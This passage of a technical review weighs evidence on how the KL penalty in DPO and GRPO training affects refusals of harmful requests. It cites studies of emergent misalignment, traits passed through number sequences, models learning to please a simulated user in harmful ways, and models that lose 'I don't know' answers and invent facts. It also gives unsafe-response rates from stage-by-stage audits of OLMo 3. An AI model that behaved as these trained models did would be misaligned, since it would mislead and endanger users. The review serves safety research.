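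The researchers compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with another model's and the score corrects for length. Starting from Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning, ordinary DPO won 18.2% of comparisons, DPO with soft updates won 27.3% and DPO with hard updates won 27.7%. The gains were smaller starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where ordinary DPO won 40.3%, soft updates 43.5% and hard updates 42.8%. They also measured KL divergence in a 2.8-billion-weight model and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 150 provocative prompts for helpfulness, harmlessness and other qualities. At low divergence, the methods scored about the same. At high divergence, models with an updated reference kept a higher average rating. Lowering β without updating the reference did not have the same effect.

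Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that moving away from the starting model isn't bad in itself. That seems fair for the qualities they rated together. But their best models were further from the starting model than ordinary DPO's best ones, and a model's average rating can be good even if one quality has got worse. Results also depended on how often the reference model was updated. On a dialogue dataset, when training copied the 2.8-billion-weight model's weights into the reference every 64 steps, the model won 29.6% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 51.0%. With a copy every 512 steps, it won 41.8% and lost 34.2%.

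*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists TR-DPO among the methods for TRL, an open-source training library, and says that a growing KL penalty comes to dominate the loss when the reference is out of date. That is a fair description of a KL penalty in reinforcement learning, but DPO has no growing penalty. For a pair with a unanimous preference, the loss and its gradient both keep shrinking as the model moves away from the reference.

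The reference doesn't have to be an earlier copy of the model. *sDPO* (2024) compared three references for training 7B models and got the best result from a different 7B model that had already been through DPO, which worked better as a reference than a 70B model. The paper's method therefore trains in steps on portions of the data, using the more aligned models from earlier steps as references for later ones. One reason to build references this way is that an outside model may introduce its own safety problems.

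### Repeated rounds for reasoning

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, applied DPO to multi-step reasoning and updated both the reference model and the data. They started with Llama-2-70B-Chat and about 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to every problem, and an automatic check sorted them into correct and incorrect. They then formed up to 10 pairs per problem, each with a correct solution marked as preferred over an incorrect one, for a total of 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round.

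They then trained the model on those pairs with β = 0.1, using the model from the previous round as both the starting point and the reference. They also added a term to the loss that raised the probability of correct solutions. Accuracy on GSM8K's test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after the first round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the next three.

The extra term was essential. Standard DPO on the first round's pairs reached 61.8%, while supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions reached 63.5%. The log-probability of the correct solutions fell during training without the term and rose with it. This is another case of likelihood displacement, here in reasoning data. Such pairs may be prone to it because a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem often share most of their steps.

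To check that repetition mattered, Pang and colleagues ran one round on twice as many pairs. It reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds. Each new round trains on responses the current model writes, so if the model has shifted probability toward a bad kind of solution, the next round can include that kind of solution as a rejected response. A single round on a fixed dataset cannot do this.

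The same procedure removes the connection to the original model. With β = 0.1, the push from a pair fades to a fifth of its initial strength at a gap of 22 nats, but the next round resets the gap to zero. By the fourth round, neither the loss nor the data involves Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Whether the model still refuses them depends on whether training on mathematics happened to change that behaviour, as in a reinforcement learning run with no KL penalty (β = 0).

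*LegalDrill* (2026), which trains small models in legal reasoning, cites five works from 2024 and 2025 that improve reasoning with repeated rounds of this kind. Repeated rounds also help on tasks other than reasoning, but they can amplify flaws in how pairs are labelled. In *AIPO* (2024), splitting a fixed amount of synthetic data into more rounds improved performance, which the paper attributes to updating both the reference and the model that writes the data. Using more rounds also led models to write much longer responses to win preferences, which can eventually reduce quality.

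### Compared with reinforcement learning at β = 0

DPO's loss compares the model with its reference model, but only through the odds of one response in a pair against the other. Reinforcement learning at β = 0 makes no comparison with a reference model, but it trains on responses sampled from the model itself. For refusals, this sampling can matter more than the lack of a reference. If the model began to give harmful answers often on a training prompt, a reinforcement learning run would sample them, and a reward that judged safety would make them less likely. DPO on a fixed dataset could not correct this, because the harmful answers are not in any pair. This is how refusals could disappear in Razin and colleagues' experiment while the loss improved.

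This advantage disappears in a verifiable-reward run on mathematics and code, which never samples answers to harmful requests. A DPO dataset can easily include such requests, since a pair needs only a label, not an automatic check. For example, Gorbatovski and colleagues used dialogue data with preferences for harmlessness as well as helpfulness. A DPO run on mathematics pairs alone has the same gap as the reinforcement learning run. Its reference model does not fill that gap, because the offsets apply only to mathematics responses.

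The two also behave differently over a long run. In an idealised DPO run with unanimous labels, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of training time. With β = 0.1, each tenfold increase in training adds about 23 nats, so growth slows sharply but never stops. Real runs may slow less, because optimisers such as Adam rescale updates and partly offset the slowdown. DPO runs are also often short. Gorbatovski and colleagues made one pass through 61,135 pairs in batches of 128, which is about 480 steps.

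GRPO's push does not fade in this way. If 63 of 64 responses to a question are correct, the wrong one gets an advantage of −7.9, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies rare failures. As long as some questions still get mixed results, training can keep moving the model for thousands of steps, and nothing slows it as the model gets further from its starting point. Such a long drift is less likely with DPO because its push fades, unless repeated rounds or reference updates keep restoring that push.

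## Experiments that measured harmful behaviour

A long GRPO run can move a model far from its starting point, but refusals suffer only if the change affects how the model answers harmful requests. Measuring the effect of β = 0 on refusals would require training the same safety-tuned model with and without the KL penalty, then counting harmful responses. Published experiments approximate this comparison in different ways. The largest set of counts covers verifiable-reward RL, but those experiments never vary the penalty.

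### Harmful responses before and after mathematics training

Cho and colleagues made these counts alongside their theorems on KL and safety. They compared eight models, each trained from a version of Qwen2.5, with the version it started from. Six were trained with verifiable-reward RL, five on mathematics and one on code. The other two, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, had supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Cho and colleagues trained three of the six RL models themselves and downloaded the rest from the SimpleRL-Zoo and CodeR1 projects.

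Every model answered 1,418 unsafe prompts from five sets. The largest set has 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of adversarial requests that covers many kinds of harm. The other four sets contain 178 hate-speech instructions, 100 requests that raise physical safety concerns, 100 harmful questions and 40 prompts on polarising subjects such as immigration.

Two judges assessed each response. One was a small model that gives a harmfulness score from 0 to 4. The other was the classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark, which answers yes or no and is instructed not to count vague or very short answers as harmful. Cho and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts before and after training to control for how dangerous each prompt was. They used a paired t-test for the scores and a method for paired yes-or-no data for the rates of harmful answers.

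For the six reinforcement learning models together, the HarmBench unsafe rate fell by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1), and the average harmfulness score fell by only 0.019. For the two supervised models together, the unsafe rate rose by 24.8 points and the score by 0.83. Cho and colleagues conclude that training with checkable rewards can improve reasoning without weakening a model's safety.

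The paper's significance test checked only whether harm had risen in the pooled results. The p-values for reinforcement learning were 0.97 and 1.00, so there was no sign of a rise on average, but harm could still have risen in some of the models. The table separates the runs by starting point. Its last column gives the change across the five sets, weighted by the number of prompts in each.

| Starting model | Training | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | Change over all five sets |
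|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 62.6% | 52.6% | −8.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 62.6% | 38.0% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code (CodeR1) | 14.3% | 14.9% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% | +4.0 |
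| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% | +34.3 |

The six reinforcement learning runs average −3.3 points, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. The entire drop comes from the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other four average +2.4 points, and the three of those that started from Instruct models average +2.3.

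Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that gave harmful help on 63% of the BeaverTails prompts before any reinforcement learning, so it had little safety behaviour to lose. The drop in its unsafe rate may not mean that it learned to refuse. The HarmBench classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers, so part of the drop could come from less complete answers. The other judge's average score on BeaverTails fell only slightly, from 2.90 out of 4 to 2.86 after GRPO and 2.76 after REINFORCE++, a related algorithm.

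It is also unclear which model the REINFORCE++ run started from. Most of the paper gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the table of reasoning scores lists the run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The row is probably misplaced, because the run's harmfulness scores and its 66% on grade-school mathematics are both close to the Math model's. If the run had started from the Instruct model, it would have raised the unsafe rate on BeaverTails from 14% to 38%.

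The Instruct models matter most for refusals, because they had been through safety tuning. The 32B model's unsafe rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is hard to explain by chance in the choice of prompts. Treating the two measurements as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 9 points for the increase. The other judge's average score also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. For the 7B model trained on mathematics, the same calculation gives −0.4 to 6 points, an interval that includes zero. The code model's unsafe rate stayed almost flat, and its average score on BeaverTails fell from 1.45 to 1.20.

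Even the rise in the 32B model occurred only on BeaverTails. On the other 418 prompts, its number of harmful responses fell by one. Each row of the table describes a single training run, so we don't know how much a repeat would differ. The results are consistent with some safety-tuned models refusing slightly less often, but they rule out a collapse like the one in the supervised models.

That contrast with supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the supervised models had learned much more. On AIME 2024, OpenThinker scored 60.0% and s1.1 scored 53.3%, against 13.3% for the model they started from. The 32B model trained with GRPO scored 16.7%, solving one more of the 30 problems than the starting model. Its score on MATH500 rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. A model that has barely changed will usually keep its refusals whatever the training method. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the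 two methods at similar accuracy on the new task, so their result is better evidence that reinforcement learning disrupts existing behaviour less, but they didn't test refusals.

The researchers gave each request under plain user and assistant labels, followed by "Let's think step by step", with no system prompt and none of the model's own chat markers. Instruct models learn to refuse in their own chat format, so the measured rates may differ from those in ordinary use. When Cho and colleagues dropped the step-by-step line, the 32B model's scores changed.

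### The penalty in those runs

Cho and colleagues report no run at β = 0. Their appendix lists β = 0.0001 for the 7B models and β = 0.001 for the 32B model, and the SimpleRL-Zoo recipe also kept a KL penalty. Cho and colleagues don't give a value for CodeR1. Even if that run had no penalty, it differed from the mathematics run in its task, its data and the team that trained it, so comparing the two couldn't isolate the effect of β.

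The study therefore doesn't test removing the penalty. Under a light penalty (β = 0.0001), harmful responses changed only slightly, in either direction. A run with no penalty might not give the same result, even though 0.0001 is close to zero. The effect of a given β depends on the length of the responses, and in the Skywork experiment a β of 0.001 was enough to stop a model improving.

The 32B model was trained with ten times the KL penalty coefficient (β) of the 7B model and showed the larger rise in harmful responses. The models also differ in size, so this comparison isn't evidence that the penalty did harm. It also provides no evidence that the penalty protected anything.

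### Losing the answer "I don't know"

A model can also refuse because a question has no answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how mathematics training affects this kind of refusal. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each for 200 steps of PPO on about 40,000 competition problems. An instruction after every question told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The reward on these problems was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".

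The researchers tested the models on 600 unanswerable word problems, 1,032 factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, and 246 unanswerable competition problems of their own. They made the competition problems by having OpenAI's o3-mini remove a condition from ordinary problems or add a contradiction. In one example from o3-mini's instructions, a girl runs a 5-kilometre charity race, and her parents give $10 for the first kilometre and double the gift for each one after it. The altered version leaves out the length of the race, so the total has no answer. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples and found that about 87% of o3-mini's alterations had worked. The test set uses only problems that people had verified.

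Refusals fell in all four models on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "I don't know" to 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate ended at or near zero on every set. Instead of refusing, the models invented assumptions and answered. When asked for a number erased from a list of unknown length, a trained model assumed a length and confidently gave 37.

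All of these runs had a KL penalty in the reward, with β = 0.001, but it did very little to prevent the fall in refusals. By the data processing inequality, a fall from 30% to 8% requires a reverse KL of only about 0.15 nats per response on those questions. At β = 0.001, that reduces the reward by 0.00015, while a correct answer adds 1. Song and colleagues did not train without the penalty, so refusals might have fallen further at β = 0, although they were already too low to fall much more.

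In a second set of runs, they restored the behaviour by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table shows how often the two instruction-tuned models gave that reply after training.

| Unanswerable questions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
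|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Factual questions | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| Competition problems | 2% | 90% | 0% | 75% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell modestly on grade-school problems, from 90% to 85%, and stayed at 72% on MATH500. Replacing 1% of the problems had little effect, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned to decline reliably only when 30% were replaced.

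Declining an unanswerable question is only partly comparable to refusing to help with a weapon. In these runs, the model could say "I don't know" to any training problem, but it lost the reward whenever it did so on an answerable one, so training directly discouraged the behaviour. A mathematics run puts much less pressure on safety refusals, because competition problems seldom provoke them.

The results on factual questions suggest the opposite, because training on one subject changed how often models said "I don't know" about another. Mathematics training lowered that rate on questions about aliens, and training with unanswerable mathematics problems raised it, to 99% in one model. Training on unrelated problems might also change how often models refuse harmful requests, but Song and colleagues did not test this.

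### A KL term in supervised fine-tuning

Researchers have varied a KL term during supervised fine-tuning on data that teaches the model something bad, and counted the harmful responses. The clearest sweep is in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that contains no visible sign of it. Liu, Dong and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a system prompt that made it malicious and had it write sequences of numbers. They cleaned the sequences, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on up to 10,000 of them.

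They then asked the fine-tuned copy eight open-ended questions, 20 times each, and had a larger model judge the answers. After fine-tuning on only numbers, 29.5% of the answers were malicious, compared with none from the original model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same procedure with its own sequences produced only 0.6% malicious answers, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

Next, they added a KL term to the training loss and tried five weights for it. Each number in the table is an average over three runs.

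| Weight on the KL term | Malicious responses | Accuracy on the number task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |

The model's accuracy on the number sequences it was being trained on drops by 12.3 points between the first row of the table and the last. Its general abilities might have declined by more or less than that. Each step towards fewer malicious responses also reduces how well the model learns the intended task. A KL term penalises every change in the model's responses, including the intended one.

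Liu, Dong and colleagues compared the KL penalty with a penalty on a single direction of change. Before training, they built a set of questions with fixed safe and malicious answers, and used the model's probabilities to calculate a score that rises as the model leans towards the malicious answers. During training, the targeted penalty applied only when the score left a narrow band around its starting value. Malicious responses fell to 6.4% with no loss of accuracy on the number task. Reaching a similar rate with the KL term lowered accuracy by roughly 12 points. Unlike a general KL term, the targeted penalty requires knowing which trait to look for, and the researchers warn that unknown or numerous traits remain a problem.

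### Misbehaviour that spreads from a narrow task

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a KL term against emergent misalignment, a related failure in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm when a user asks an ordinary question about daily life.

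Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, bad legal advice, bad medical advice and bad security advice. The KL term, with a weight of 0.1, compared the model with the original on the same harmful training examples, so it never measured how the model answered general questions. Training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, so switching the adapter off restored the original model. This avoided storing a second copy of the model, which had made the penalty memory-intensive in some reasoning recipes.

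The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge labelled as misaligned. The general questions were unrelated to the training data, while the other columns cover new questions on the same subject as that data.

| Training data | General questions, no KL term | With KL term | Same subject, no KL term | With KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
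| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The KL term removed at least 90% of the misaligned answers to general questions. It also weakened what the model learned about the subject itself, but by less, 31–62%. In the 32B model, the KL term reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 35–41% to 3–6% when the training data was one of the three kinds of advice, and from 4% to none when it was insecure code.

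This is the best experimental evidence that a KL term measured on one kind of prompt can protect behaviour on another. The KL bounds don't guarantee this protection, but it largely held in these experiments. It may be easier to get here than in a mathematics run, because the harmful behaviour on general questions came from the same bad examples that the KL term made harder to learn. In a mathematics run, any loss of refusals would be a side effect of learning something harmless, and a penalty weak enough to allow that learning might also allow the side effect.

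Kaczér and colleagues tested whether the KL term hinders learning on harmless tasks. They made up algebra problems in which symbols such as + and × swap meanings. Fine-tuned models solved 30% to 38% of them without the KL term, but only 0% or 1% with it, no better than before training. The KL term did not hurt performance when the symbols kept their usual meanings, and it raised the score on a test of questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, from 41.6% to 44.6%. How much the KL term hinders learning seems to depend on how strongly the new task contradicts what the model already does. These results support the argument in *DAPO* for dropping the penalty, but also show that learning something new doesn't always require going far from the starting model.

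Mixing harmless examples into the training data avoided this drawback. Kaczér and colleagues added the ordinary instruction-following examples whose probability was lowest under deliberately misaligned models relative to the original model. They left out refusals, which had made the model's other answers less coherent. Adding 5% extra data reduced the 7B model's misaligned answers to general questions by 94% on average, and the model learned the swapped algebra as well as before. In the 32B model, the KL term protected against misalignment better than the extra data did after training on insecure code, medical advice or security advice, but worse after training on legal advice.

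Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the protection a KL penalty gives is fragile. After a model has learned a narrow harmful task under the penalty, a little further training without it is enough for the misbehaviour to spread. This would matter for schedules like the one in *ReToolSQL*, which starts with a penalty and then reduces its weight β to 0, though that recipe trains on database queries, not harmful examples.

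Neither study establishes what value of β to use in reinforcement learning. A weight of 0.1 was enough in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, but even a weight of 1 left most of the malicious responses in place in the number experiment. Both studies also used supervised data that, unlike correct answers to mathematics problems, pushed the model towards harm.

### Varying β in reinforcement learning

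*Safety Instincts* (2025) varied β in reinforcement learning and measured safety, but its reward was designed to make models safer. The method rewards low-entropy responses, on the theory that a safety-tuned model is more certain when it refuses than when it complies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with a defence success rate (the share of attacks the model resists) of 84.3%.

| β | Defence success rate |
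|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 99.1% |
| 0.005 | 98.3% |
| 0.01 | 93.6% |

In this sweep, the weakest penalty produced the safest model. The reward favoured refusing, and the penalty held the model closer to a starting point that refused less. The weakest penalty also damaged other abilities the most, lowering scores by 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 on a coding one, which the study attributes to overfitting to refusals. The best general scores came at β = 0.005. All four runs had a penalty, so the sweep did not test β = 0.

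Whether a KL penalty makes a model safer therefore depends on whether the reward, or its side effects, would otherwise make the model more or less safe. A sweep with a safety reward can't show how the penalty affects safety under a mathematics reward.

Kaczér and colleagues compared β = 0 with several positive values in an ordinary mathematics run. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 grade-school problems for one pass through the data. A language model scored each response on its format and the correctness of its answer. The table gives accuracy on 100 new problems, averaged over three runs.

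| β | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 66.3% |
| 0 | 90.7% |
| 0.1 | 87.7% |
| 0.3 | 78.3% |
| 1 | 61.3% |

At β = 1, the model was less accurate after training than before. At β = 0.1, a hundred times the value *DeepSeek-R1* used, the loss in accuracy was only 3 points. Such a large β may have been tolerable because grade-school problems have short solutions, over which less divergence can build up.

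This experiment has the right starting model and the right comparison, but it measures only accuracy and reward. Kaczér and colleagues asked their supervised models 24 general questions, and asking the four reinforcement learning models the same questions would have shown whether they also differed in safety. The researchers say their work covers reinforcement learning only thinly.

They tried mixing in harmless examples here too, by alternating batches of GRPO with batches of supervised fine-tuning. When those examples made up 20% of the data, accuracy was 93.7%. This was slightly higher than in the run with no penalty and no added data, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Again, they did not test for harm.

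The nearest comparison on readable reasoning comes from *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model over several turns to write CUDA kernels, programs for Nvidia's graphics processors. The model began to produce nonsensical and repetitive text. The developers suspected that training had become unstable, so they compared runs with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) and without one (β = 0). The reward levelled off with the penalty, and they concluded that the penalty slowed learning. They instead limited the size of each update by clipping the gradient aggressively, which worked. They published reward curves for the comparison but no score for readability, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would have kept the text coherent.

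None of these studies trains a safety-tuned model on a verifiable reward both with and without the KL penalty, then counts harmful responses or scores how readable the model's reasoning is. Such a comparison may exist in work that these researchers don't discuss, and it would not take much compute at the scale of the experiments above. Without one, the effect of β = 0 on refusals has to be estimated from studies that each leave out part of this comparison.

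One reason the effect could be small even without a penalty is that GRPO can reinforce only what the model already does fairly often. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares GRPO with KTO, a method that trains on individual responses labelled good or bad. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct plays the user and supplies the reward, so a model can score well by pleasing that user in harmful ways. The KTO setup picks the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from 160 candidates across many prompts, so a rare harmful strategy can enter training if it happens to score well. GRPO compares only a few responses to the same prompt (five in these runs), so a rare strategy is unlikely to appear among them.

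Under GRPO, a safety-tuned model that almost always refuses gives the algorithm very few harmful responses to reinforce, whatever the value of β. This protection weakens if training on something else makes refusals less frequent. In these experiments, safety tuning could reduce or increase harmful behaviour, depending on how the researchers designed the environment.

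## Safety measured in released models, stage by stage

Some developers publish a copy of their model after every stage of training, so outsiders can count harmful answers before and after a stage that had no KL penalty. The Allen Institute for AI does this for OLMo 3, and Latif and colleagues audited twelve of its 7B checkpoints. Their audit covers complete training runs on models that people download and use. It can show how refusals changed without the penalty, but it can't show how many the penalty would have preserved, because no copy of these models went through the same reinforcement learning with one.

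### How the institute trained OLMo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three families of models that share one base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and are trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Instruct models answer directly. They go through the same three stages, but their fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model. The RL-Zero models are trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

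The institute's reinforcement learning system, OlmoRL, is a version of GRPO with several changes taken from DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Its objective has no KL term. Ettinger and colleagues write that omitting the term is common practice, allows less restricted updates, and did not cause over-optimisation or unstable training. The Think models' responses average more than 10,000 tokens during this stage. At that length, even a small β can make the KL penalty on a response as large as the reward for a correct answer.

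The Think models trained on about 105,000 prompts in this stage: 29% on following precise instructions, 29% on mathematics, 22% on code and 20% on general chat. Programs check responses to the first three kinds. For chat, another language model, Qwen3 32B, scores each response from 0 to 1 for quality, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. OLMo 3's training therefore differs from a run on mathematics and code alone, because responses to a fifth of its prompts are scored on more than correctness.

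The amount of safety data also changes from stage to stage. The table counts the examples that the institute lists under safety.

| Stage | All examples | Safety examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, supervised | 2,268,468 | 89,642 | 4.0% |
| Think, DPO | 200,000 | 11,881 | 5.9% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 104,869 | 0 | 0% |
| Instruct, supervised | 2,152,112 | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| Instruct, DPO | 259,922 | 26,671 | 10.3% |
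| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 171,950 | 0 | 0% |

Some harmful requests may still have entered the reinforcement learning stage through the chat prompts. A third of the Think models' chat prompts come from the fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, an earlier model from the institute, which included safety prompts. Another third come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. If Qwen3 32B scored refusals higher than harmful answers, training on the harmful requests would have favoured refusing.

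### Unsafe answers at each stage

Latif and colleagues used two public sets of harmful requests. SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts in 44 categories, but a loading error left 436 prompts. AILuminate has 1,200 prompts covering twelve hazards, including weapons, privacy and self-harm. Each checkpoint gave one answer per prompt, always choosing the most probable next token. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, labelled the final answer unsafe if it gave substantive help with the harmful request. Anything else counted as safe, even if the checkpoint had misunderstood the request instead of refusing it. The labels don't cover the reasoning a Think model writes before its answer.

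The last column scores the SORRY-Bench answers with a second judge, a model that the benchmark's developers trained to decide whether an answer fulfils the request. This judge is much stricter than the first, so only changes within a column are comparable.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
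| Think, supervised | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| Instruct, supervised | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |

Most of the safety gain came from supervised fine-tuning. The DPO stage then raised the unsafe rate in all four comparisons, and reinforcement learning lowered it in three. Under the second judge, the unsafe rate also rose after DPO on both branches and fell after reinforcement learning on the Think branch, but it fell by less than a point after reinforcement learning on the Instruct branch.

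DPO was the less safe stage here, even though its loss includes a reference model. We would expect the opposite if a reference model protected refusals and its absence weakened them. These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty always weakens refusals, but the individual changes are small. If we treat the two measurements in each comparison as independent, both increases on AILuminate after DPO are too large to attribute to the choice of prompts. The increases on SORRY-Bench are not, because it has about a third as many prompts. Of the four changes during reinforcement learning, only the Think model's fall on SORRY-Bench passes the same test, and only narrowly.

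Testing the same checkpoint again also gives slightly different results. When Latif and colleagues repeated the test on the fine-tuned Instruct model with the same settings, its unsafe rate was 3.9% instead of 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and 5.4% instead of 4.8% on AILuminate. The Instruct model's changes during reinforcement learning, −1.4 and +0.9 points, are not much larger. Each checkpoint also comes from a single training run, and a second run on the same data could have produced a different unsafe rate.

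The gap in unsafe rates between the Think and Instruct models does not reliably show the effect of reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, the Think model's rate was already 5.9 points higher on SORRY-Bench and 9.0 points higher on AILuminate. Over the two later stages, these gaps narrowed to 3.7 and 5.6 points, so the unpenalised reinforcement learning did not create them.

### A second set of scores, from the developers

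Ettinger and colleagues report a safety score of their own for each stage, on which higher is safer. It covers the 32B models too.

| Model | After supervised | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO made both 7B models very slightly safer by the developers' scores but less safe by the audit's. The developers' scores show a clear loss from DPO only in the 32B Instruct model. Both sets of scores show the Think model becoming safer during reinforcement learning, and neither shows a large change in the 7B Instruct model.

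The best evidence on long unpenalised training comes from the 32B Think model. The institute stopped its reinforcement learning after 750 steps for the first release, then continued to 2,300 steps for OLMo 3.1 Think. Over the extra steps, the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Only one score in the developers' table rose more, on a test of following precise instructions. If drift without a penalty steadily destroyed refusals, a run three times as long should have shown it. The result may depend on the training data, though, because the extra steps were further passes through the same mixed prompts, including chat prompts that a language model scored.

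Another experiment supports this explanation. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Think model only on following precise instructions, its accuracy on that task rose but its general chat quality fell. Training on the full mixture gave similar accuracy on instructions without the loss in chat quality, which they credit to the judge's scores for chat. A reward can preserve a behaviour without a reference model, as long as the training prompts call for that behaviour.

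### Why DPO and reinforcement learning might have moved safety

The institute built its DPO data mainly to improve ability. For the Think models, the preferred response to each prompt came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model. Most of the Instruct pairs came from the same two models with reasoning switched off, and a GPT model judged the responses in others.

These choices suggest two reasons why the unsafe rate could have risen. First, the preferred responses may have been less safe than those the model already gave. On the developers' score, Qwen3 32B without reasoning gets 81.6, well below the fine-tuned Instruct models at 89.5 and 92.1. This doesn't explain the rise in the Think models, because Qwen3 32B with reasoning scores 69.0, slightly above the 7B Think model's 65.8. The other possible reason is likelihood displacement, which made refusals disappear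 in Razin and colleagues' experiment when most pairs contained two refusals. Some OLMo pairs must also have contained two refusals, since even the smallest Qwen3 model doesn't help with every harmful request. Nobody has checked whether those pairs caused the increase.

Reinforcement learning then started from the DPO checkpoint. With the usual KL penalty, that checkpoint would have been the reference model, and the penalty would have resisted a fall in the unsafe rate as much as a rise. On SORRY-Bench, it would have kept the Think model closer to the DPO checkpoint's 12.2% than to the 7.6% the model reached. A penalty measured from the fine-tuned model would have pulled the model toward 8.9%, the rate before DPO. A developer who wants to keep a penalty for safety therefore has to test every stage to find the safest one.

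### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The RL-Zero models show the effect of the reward more clearly because they all started from the same base model, with no fine-tuning or DPO before RL. They differ in their training prompts and in how their answers were scored.

| Training prompts | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
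| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| Following instructions | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| General chat | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
| Mixture of all four | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |

After training on mathematics, the closest match to recipes like DAPO, the unsafe rate fell by 3.9 points on one benchmark and rose by 3.8 on the other, which is consistent with a small or zero effect. Cho and colleagues saw a similarly small change of 2.6 points when they trained a Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics under a light penalty.

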